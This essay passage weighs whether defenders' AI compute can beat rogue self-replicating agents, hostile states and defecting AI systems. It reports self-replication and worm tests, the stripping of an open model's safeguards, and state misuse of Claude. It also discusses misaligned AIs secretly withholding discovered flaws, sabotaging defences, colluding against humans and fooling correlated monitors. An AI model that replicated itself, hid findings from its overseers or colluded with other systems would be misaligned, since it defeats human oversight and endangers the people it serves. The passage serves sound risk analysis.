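Rogue agents could be both hard to eliminate and few, partly because the world's supply of compute is so large. The world's AI chips had a total capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this estimate to 8 January 2026. Five per cent of 15 million is 750,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $13 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour each. A gang or a group of agents spending that much would be hard to overlook.

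It is much harder to keep hostile systems from getting 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if these five companies' customer checks kept out every rogue agent, other owners would still hold more than 4 million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand is about 0.2% of that, so a few smaller cloud companies with careless checks might be enough to supply them.

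Rogue agents also have to grow as fast as everyone else to keep their share of the world's AI compute. The total grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a population that only doubled its chips each year would fall behind.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

In METR's account, agents must also be able to set up working copies of themselves without human help. AISI built tests for the skills involved, which *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides into four areas: acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights (the parameters that make it work), setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time.

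Black and colleagues tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, which takes only about a 7% chance on each attempt. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did this well in nine groups. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread, but they struggled with the identity checks that many sellers of compute require and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

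RepliBench tested each skill separately. In May 2026 Palisade Research tested most of the sequence in a single task (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single A100 (an older Nvidia chip than the H100), succeeded in 33% of runs. A larger Qwen model that needed two H100s succeeded in 19%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Including those runs, the larger model succeeded only 7% of the time.

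Closed models improved quickly on the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. They had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

In the longest test, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and copied itself to three more in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If a population doubled at each step at that pace, it would pass 10,000 machines in about half a day. That growth would require thousands of unprotected servers with large AI chips. Palisade deliberately gave each target one easy flaw and no other defences. The agents were told to replicate and didn't have to search the internet for a target.

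Even under these conditions, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell along the chain, from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would reach the third server.

In practice, copies of a hostile system could retry failed attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) tested this with a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The worm used an AI model that runs on a single chip, and was released from one machine into an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until one got in.

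All these tests measure whether agents can replicate, but give little evidence of whether they would try. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use agents to automate known hacking techniques. If nobody can stop a worm once it has started, who started it may have little effect on the size of the hostile minority.

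### When a population grows

An agent that can copy itself may still belong to a shrinking population, if defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model of animal populations to this case. Suppose that there are *N* agents and that each makes one attempt to add others in a period of length *τ*. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, each success adds *κ* new agents on average, and a fraction *μ* of the existing agents is lost in the same period. The population then changes at the rate

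*τ* · d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*)

The population grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If each success adds one agent and the population loses 20% of its agents each period, agents need a success rate above 20%. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate against Palisade's first server would be enough, but the larger model's 9% and 6% rates at the later servers would not. The number of agents doesn't affect whether the population grows in this version, because gains and losses are both proportional to it.

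If agents share discoveries and divide up the work, their chance of success can rise with their number. Crawley and Tanaka find that a population of such agents can have a critical size, below which it dies out and above which it grows, without any individual agent becoming more capable.

For example, suppose that a lone agent has a 10% chance of success, and that *N* agents working together have a chance of 1 − 0.9 · *N*^(−0.05). This formula has the same general form as the curve in Crawley and Tanaka's model, but the numbers are invented. If a success adds one agent for each existing member and 20% of members are lost each period, the critical size is about 11 agents. If defenders raise the losses to 30%, the critical size rises to about 150. A fairly small improvement in defence can therefore make it much harder for a population to get started. The example also shows why testing a few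 agents together may not reveal what a large group could do.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't offer it as a forecast. It assumes that agents never run short of machines to take over and that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. Both assumptions favour the agents, because they would probably take the easiest machines first and a larger population would be easier to notice. Growth might therefore slow and stop long before the agents held a significant share of the world's compute, but nobody knows whether it would stop before they held 10,000 chips.

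### What model a minority would run

Rogue agents or criminals with their own chips also need a model to run, and it has to be an open-weight one unless they steal the weights of a closed model. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI also judged its cyber abilities to be level with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

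AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the recent jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

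*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. In CAISI's earlier run of the test, the best closed models succeeded on about half the flaws. If the two sets of results are comparable, a hostile minority with GLM-5.3 would still have a weaker model than the best defenders.

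GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Anthropic got past them in 64% to 100% of its tests, depending on the approach. The $4,400 experiment that ITmedia describes removed most of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the altered model did only a few per cent worse than the original on some of the cyber tests. Only one person has to pay the $4,400, because anyone can share an altered copy of an open-weight model. Ten thousand chips could do the experiment's computing in about 13 minutes.

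Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, but others also rate GLM-5.3 highly. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's judgement that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed some multistage attacks in tests by Irregular. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had already helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model.

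GLM-5.3, one of the best open-weight models, needs a great deal of hardware to run at a workable level (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The worm and Palisade's most successful open-weight agent each needed only one chip. A self-spreading system can therefore use either a small model that fits on many machines or a stronger one that fits on few.

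The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash shows that the choice may become less painful. With 20 minutes of help from a person, it turned known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40. Renting 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day, which would pay for more than 23,000 such jobs, although each would still need 20 minutes of help from a person or a more capable agent.

### Working out the ratio

If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents and hostile systems have 10,000, everyone else has about 1,500 times as much compute. The current ratio is probably higher. A year's growth at the rate Epoch AI reports would bring the world's total to about 39 million and the ratio to 3,900. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher starting point of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, which would raise the ratio further. These totals are uncertain, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip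 Sales* span a factor of about two. The totals also include chips that owners have received but may not have switched on.

A much larger uncertainty is how many of these chips do security work. There seems to be no public measurement of the share that goes to security, so the 1% and 0.1% in this table are assumptions:

| Share of the world's AI compute doing security work | Defenders' advantage over 10,000 H100s, with a world stock of 15 million | The same, with 39 million |
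|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 to 1 | 3,900 to 1 |
| 1% | 15 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

At an exchange ratio of 5, defenders win in the second row but lose in the third, even with the larger stock. To win, they would need to use more than 0.33% of the smaller stock or 0.13% of the larger one. At an exchange ratio of 20, they would need to use more than 1.3% or 0.5%. Whether the majority is large enough therefore depends more on how owners use their chips than on how many chips the world has.

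Rental costs give some idea of which share of the chips is realistic. Renting 1% of 15 million chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.6 billion a year, a little over 1% of the $213 billion that forecasters expected organisations to spend on cyberdefence in 2025. The security industry could afford it, but much of that budget already goes on staff and conventional software, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone has bought the compute.

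The table also assumes that hostile systems use all their chips to attack. Agents that rent chips have to use some of them to earn the rent. If that takes half their chips, the defenders' advantage doubles (in the second row, from 15:1 to 30:1). Agents that steal chips pay no rent, but the chips' owners have a reason to look for them.

Defenders could also raise their share. OpenAI could have supplied the whole 1% in 2025 with about 9% of its compute, but it would have had to take those chips from research or paying customers. Hostile systems could also use all of the 10,000 chips to attack one network, while defenders would have to spread their 150,000 over everything they had to protect.

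## States and other attackers that are not a small minority

A state doesn't need to rent chips under a false name. The Chinese company Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about eight times METR's benchmark of 10,000 for rogue agents, and a small part of China's total. If a country or company with a large share of the world's compute becomes the attacker, the second premise of the hopeful argument no longer holds.

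### Who has the compute

*Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's latest estimate by country, uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%, but that estimate measured the performance of large computer clusters, so the drop in China's share may come from the change of method. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

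Ownership is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures imply a total of about 20 million, somewhat more than the 15 million Epoch AI estimated in January 2026.

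Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. With the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China bought legally or made itself, the central estimate gives China about 9% of the world's total. The top of the range gives it 14%, still less than the one-sixth that defenders can tolerate at an exchange ratio of 5.

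None of these figures shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers abroad can rent it through the cloud. Chinese companies can generally rent compute this way legally, and neither the ownership figures nor the smuggling estimate includes what they rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a category called "Other", and its "China" category means companies based in China, not the Chinese government.

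The table below gives the exchange ratio above which each possible attacker would beat everyone else combined, based on a world total of 20 million. The shares overlap because some measure where compute is located, some who owns it and some who uses it.

| Possible attacker | Share of the world's AI compute | Highest exchange ratio at which everyone else wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents with 10,000 H100s | 0.05% | 2,000 |
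| OpenAI, by use | 9% | 10 |
| China, by location | 10% | 9 |
| Google, by ownership | 25% | 3 |
| United States, by location | 72% | 0.4 |

The table assumes that both sides use all their chips in the contest, which neither would do. If China used 1% of its compute for attack, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents, the rest of the world would need 100,000 to defend itself at an exchange ratio of 5. That is 0.6% of what it has, and renting it would cost about $1.8 billion a year. If China used 10%, the rest of the world would need a million, which would cost about $18 billion a year. The rest of the world could afford that, but governments and companies would have to agree on who pays and whose networks the chips protect.

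### What state hackers have done so far

Bengio and colleagues cite a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude models against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

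People chose the targets and approved the step from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At that rate, one person could supervise 24 to 30 agents at once. A state with enough chips could therefore run many more operations without training many more hackers.

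But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other defenders check its account. The company based the figure of 80 to 90% on the speed, number and pattern of requests. By that kind of measure, an agent that makes thousands of routine requests does nearly all the work, even if the operation depends on a few human decisions. Anthropic also sees only what its own models do, so it can't tell how much work the group did with other tools.

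The campaign is weak evidence about how much compute a state can bring to an attack, because the group used an American company's service. Its agents ran on chips that anyone measuring each side's compute would have counted as the defenders'. Using the service also made the operation easier to stop. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it found them, which it couldn't have done if the group had run an open-weight model in a data centre such as Horinger.

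Anthropic's next long account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Other cases had ties to China, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. People often supervised these attacks without carrying them out themselves (Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)).

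CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic thinks AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If so, states' main remaining advantages are things criminals still can't get, such as very large amounts of compute and protection from arrest.

Patience is another advantage, and it takes hardly any compute. In February 2024 US agencies and their foreign partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some of them, it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, and China denied any involvement. (The FBI had already acted against a botnet that the group used to hide its traffic.)

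Defenders failed to meet the second standard of success against Volt Typhoon, because they did not evict the intruders before they could entrench themselves. Suppose a state breaks into 1,000 networks and defenders find half of the remaining intrusions each year. After five years, the state would still have undetected access to about 31 networks. More compute could help defenders search old logs for signs of such intruders, but only in organisations that keep logs and let somebody search them.

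### Why a state is harder to outspend

People who attack on behalf of a state rarely have to fear the police, because their government can refuse to arrest or extradite them. It is also hard to take away a state's computing power. A court can order an American cloud company to cut off a criminal gang, but outsiders could shut down a Chinese government data centre only by hacking or bombing it, and either could start a war.

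This protection lets a state keep trying. If each route has about a 6% chance of working and the state loses only a few accounts and servers when one fails, a state that tries 50 routes has about a 96% chance of getting through, compared with 12% for an intruder that risks permanent shutdown each time. Defenders can't remove the attacker, so they have to find and fix the weaknesses it uses.

A state can also choose where to use its compute. Suppose it commits all its compute to one of 100 possible targets, while the rest of the world divides nine times as much equally among them. The target then gets 0.09 units of defence for each unit of attack, when it needs 5. Even with only two possible targets, it would get 4.5, and the defenders would still lose.

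Defenders do better if some of their work, such as patching software that all the targets use, protects every target. Suppose they put a fraction *f* of their compute into this shared work and divide the rest equally among the targets. Each target then has 9*f* + 0.09(1 − *f*) units of protection for each unit of attack. This exceeds 5 once *f* is above 55%, so a nine-to-one majority can beat a concentrated attack if most of its work is useful to every target. Shared work helps less with flaws in how one water utility has set up its network, and a state that studies a single target for years will probably look for such flaws.

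Defenders can also hold compute in reserve and send it to whoever comes under attack. Armies take days or weeks to move, while a cloud company can assign 100,000 chips to a new job far more quickly. But the reserve only helps if someone notices the attack and the victim gives the extra agents access to its systems. Victims may hesitate to give that access to agents they have never worked with.

A state that puts most of its compute into one attack has less left to protect its own power grid, banks and data centres, and has to interrupt the research or commercial work those chips were running. Using 1% of its chips would barely affect either, so a small, concentrated operation is more plausible than the all-out contest in the table.

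Better alignment doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Engineers often call an AI system aligned if it does what its owner intends, and a state's hacking agents can fully meet that definition, with state officials overseeing them. GTG-1002's operators had to deceive Claude about the purpose of their work and then check results it had invented. A more obedient and truthful model would have saved them both tasks. Compute therefore counts toward the majority in the hopeful argument only if the people who control it want to prevent harm, and no technical test of the AI can establish that.

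Many governments want to prevent some harms and cause others. The same agency may fix security flaws in its own country's power stations and look for ways to break into a rival's, so its chips can count toward the defenders' compute at one time and the attackers' at another.

### The United States and the largest companies

The same reasoning applies to the United States, which is widely believed to have made Stuxnet with Israel. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. If all the AI compute on American territory were used to attack other countries, those countries would have only 28% of the world's total. They could defend themselves only if defence took less than 0.4 units of compute for each unit of attack.

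Private companies own most of that compute, so the American government would have to buy what it needed or compel them to provide it. The Chinese government would have to do the same with Chinese companies, though it may find them easier to compel. Still, nobody can assemble a majority of the world's compute today without chips in the United States, so for people elsewhere, the hopeful argument depends on the American government and a few American companies remaining on the defenders' side.

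One of those companies could also misuse its share. At an exchange ratio of 5, everyone else could not defeat an attack using Google's quarter of the world's compute, but could defeat one using China's tenth. But Google doesn't use all of its chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8% of the world's total. Anthropic used about 1.2 million and Meta's laboratory about a million. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories' share may become much larger within a few years.

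Companies have less protection than states. Police can arrest their executives and enter their data centres, as long as the government is willing to act. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their compute, so Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google could cut them off. A cloud provider could not do this to a laboratory that owns its data centres, as SpaceXAI largely does.

A faction inside a company would need far less than the company's full share of compute to mount an attack. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, well above METR's benchmark. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, where an attack might pass for an experiment. The colleagues and managers who could notice it are better placed to stop it than anyone outside the company, however much the rest of the world spends on chips.

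### Deterrence

If defenders can't count on outspending a state, they may still be able to persuade it not to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that any state close to dominating the others through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether or not it kept control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps first by quietly corrupting its training runs and in the end by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to dominate the others.

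Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already close to this condition, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. States would have to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues also list surveillance of rival projects and the choice of thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution.

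A state may find it easier to detect a rival's hardware than to learn what it is being used for. Epoch AI worked out the size of the Horinger site partly from satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment, but the images don't show whether the chips are running a chatbot, training a more powerful model or searching for flaws in a foreign power grid. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may bomb a data center that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fear of a rival's rapid growth could tempt a state to strike while it still can.

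The strategy is also hard to reconcile with the hopeful argument, because it relies on AI projects being relatively easy to sabotage. If Buterin is right that software will eventually have almost no serious flaws, a state won't be able to stop a rival's project by hacking it. To deter the rival, it will have to threaten physical attack, which is far more dangerous.

Deterrence against bids for dominance also doesn't cover everyday espionage. A state gains from attacking a target if the probability of success times the value of success exceeds the probability of punishment times the harm it would do to the state. Suppose GTG-1002 succeeded against 5 of its 30 targets and that victims can identify the attacker half the time. Punishment would then deter it only if the harm to the state were more than a third of the value of a successful intrusion. The only penalty Anthropic reported was the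 loss of the attackers' accounts. Attacks on a power grid are easier to deter because the victim could respond with force, and this may be why the agencies that reported on Volt Typhoon expected it to wait for a crisis.

### Export controls and agreements

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect deterrence to work on terrorists and small pariah states. They instead want governments to track high-end chips and keep them from such groups. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and such restrictions could also keep a larger rival below the share of compute it would need to win.

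Huawei can't yet replace the missing chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A change in American policy would matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so such a sale would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

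Both governments have made such sales difficult, because their restrictions together leave Chinese companies almost nowhere to use the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, American rules allow Chinese customers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

Export controls can limit China's total compute, but roughly a third of it is already smuggled, and tighter rules have increased the incentive to smuggle. They can't prevent a small, concentrated attack, for which 1% of China's present chips might be enough. They also make the rest of the world more dependent on the country with 72%.

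An agreement between the United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, could reduce the danger from both. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel is most useful when neither government wanted the attack. If runaway agents on Chinese servers broke into an American utility, China could tell the US that it had not ordered the attack and help shut the agents down before the US retaliated. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim, so the other would need a way to check it, such as server logs or inspectors in the data centre.

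## Hostile systems inside the majority

Runaway agents also make it harder to measure which side has the majority of compute, because the chips they run on count as the defenders' until the agents turn hostile. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the break-in, the chips running those agents would have counted as the defenders'.

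Compute that changes sides is both a loss to one side and a gain to the other. Suppose defenders have 90% of all compute, an advantage of 9 to 1. If a tenth of their compute shuts down, the advantage falls to 8.1 to 1. If that tenth changes sides instead, the advantage falls to 4.3 to 1. It falls to 2.1 to 1 if a quarter changes sides, and the two sides are even at 44%. At an exchange ratio of 5, the defenders lose once about 7% of their compute has changed sides.

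Defenders can tolerate more defection if they have few enemies outside the majority. Against rogue agents with 0.05% of the world's compute, the limit on defection at the same ratio is almost 17%. OpenAI has 9% of the world's compute and Google DeepMind has 8%. If everyone else committed all their chips, they would have more than enough compute to defend against either company's systems, but only about enough to defend against both.

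An insider can also do more with each chip, because it doesn't have to break in. If each of four barriers gives an attacker a 50% chance of passing, an outsider has about a 6% chance of passing all four. A system that already works behind the first three, using passwords the defenders gave it, has a 50% chance. An insider may also do harm without attacking, by hiding what it finds. If a bug-finding system finds all 1,000 flaws in a program but reports only 990, an accomplice who knows about the other ten can use them, and running the same system for longer won't reveal them to the defenders.

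### What AI systems can already reach

AI developers have already given their models extensive access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a later post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

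Claude writes code and also automatically reviews proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and it found the cause in about two hours. People still direct and review the work, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spends the same number of hours on review as before has an eighth as much time for each line.

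These figures measure how much access Claude has, not whether it would misuse that access. But a company that began to distrust its model would get much less done without it. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates from Anthropic's figures that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, if the new code is as good as the old. He says this is his own opinion and others at METR disagree.

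### Why many systems might defect together

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin, Abram Demski pointed out that the defensive technology Buterin is counting on would come from AI. If a defence threatened the AIs' plans, they could fail to make it or make a poor version. Demski doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would solve the problem, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that one AI's output can get into another's training data and make the second behave like the first.

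Kokotajlo describes a case in which every superintelligence is misaligned. The first ones use their lead to prevent rivals from appearing, by arranging mergers or driving other companies out of business with better products. After that, only the misaligned AIs develop defences, and they sabotage any that would hinder them.

How much a shared cause of failure matters depends on the exchange ratio. Suppose ten companies have equal shares of all the world's compute, and each company's systems have a 5% chance of being secretly misaligned. Suppose also that misaligned systems join forces and that both sides use all their chips:

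| Exchange ratio | Companies whose defection would beat the rest | Chance of this if the risks are independent | Chance if all ten go wrong together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 5% |

Demski's point is most damaging in the first two rows, where independent failures would almost never be numerous enough to cause a defeat. In the last two rows, one or two defectors are enough to cause one, so ten separate chances of failure are worse than a single shared one.

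Nobody has measured how strongly misalignment in one company's systems predicts it in another's, but researchers have measured shared mistakes, which are easier to observe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

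This is only indirect evidence for Demski's argument. Three models may misjudge an election because they learned from the same news reports, but that shared error gives little reason to expect that they would all try to seize a data centre.

Shared weaknesses could, however, let an outsider turn many systems hostile at once. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attacks it takes to defeat most of a group of models. They took 20 small models that read handwritten digits and trained them all on the answers of a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, far fewer attacks were enough to defeat 85% of the group, although each model on its own was about as easy to fool as before. Language models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also appeared to share more weaknesses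 than the models they were built from. A company that tests each of its defending systems separately could miss these shared weaknesses.

### Whether people would notice

Tom Davidson doubts that AIs could withhold defensive work without being detected. He imagines that employees of OpenBrain, the leading company in *AI 2027*, ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI left out, the employees have some evidence of misalignment, and they can train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admits that a real company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that the exercise might not help much.

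Kokotajlo replied that experts could easily list steps OpenAI isn't taking to guard against a dangerous concentration of power, yet there is no consensus that this makes the company sinister. He argued that a misaligned AI could likewise make a show of funding many defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thought a united staff would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it.

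Davidson's test may work better in security than in open-ended research, because a company can give its AI system code that contains known flaws and count how many it reports. But honest systems also miss flaws, which makes dishonest ones harder to detect. If an honest system misses 20% and a dishonest one misses 25%, the company needs about 400 known flaws to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A system that withholds only one flaw in a thousand would almost certainly pass.

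### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong post, also predicts that they would take the same side, even though they might want different things.

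A commenter called GideonF wasn't convinced. If three misaligned AIs can expect a third of the future's resources each, one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in return for 80%. It should accept if it is at least 42% as likely to receive its share from humanity as from the conspiracy. Humanity could win over a member of a larger conspiracy with a smaller offer, since each of 20 equal partners can expect only 5%.

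Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine, and that the superintelligence would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to verify its good faith, it would rig the tools, even ones that came with mathematical proofs. The objection is weaker for systems that people can still shut down, because people can enforce the deal themselves.

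Davidson thinks humans may have an advantage in making deals because they can bind themselves through courts and contracts, while AIs that plan to break the law have less reason to believe one another's promises. Humans would need only one AI to report the others. Finnveden supports offering deals, but he doubts that humans would credibly promise a large share of the future. He also expects that people would eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. For example, if two systems that guard a power grid accuse each other of sabotage, the operator may have no other source to consult.

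### Human insiders and stolen weights

A person inside the majority can also turn its compute against it. An engineer who can secretly alter a widely used model doesn't need chips of their own, because customers and colleagues will run the altered version on theirs. The danger then depends on how many systems run that model.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the defenders' share of compute unchanged, since they keep the original, and the thief still has to find chips to run the copy. But the copy removes the defenders' advantage in quality. The best closed models are several months ahead of open-weight ones, and a successful theft could erase that lead in a day.

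The size of the weights gives defenders some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes almost 12 days, which gives the company more time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

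### Using several different models

The usual remedy for shared weaknesses is diversity. Dung and Mai argue that having several layers of protection helps only as far as they fail in different circumstances, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that write software and check it. Let *b* be the probability that the builder leaves a flaw in a particular piece of work, and *t* the probability that the tester misses it. The average probability that a piece of work ends up with a flaw that the tester has missed is

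E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first term is the product of their average failure rates. The second, the covariance, is positive when they tend to fail on the same work. Suppose each fails 55% of the time on the hardest tenth of the work and 5% of the time on the rest, for an average failure rate of 10%. If the same work is hard for both, 3.25% of the work ends up with an undetected flaw, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

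Ghanem warns that buying the tester from a different company doesn't make it independent, because companies train their models on much of the same public code. He cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and every model made broadly the same errors. For the kinds of flaw they cover, conventional code analysers and formal verification don't share the models' blind spots. Ghanem presents the claim that building, defending and testing would all fail together as a hypothesis, not a finding.

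The same problem limits what defenders gain from adding monitors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that if the errors of AI monitors have a correlation of *r*, combining monitors can't reduce the variance of the error below *r* times that of a single monitor. If *r* were 0.77, as in the forecasting study, a million monitors would reduce the variance only as much as about 1.3 independent ones. If *r* were 0.2, they would reduce it as much as five independent ones.

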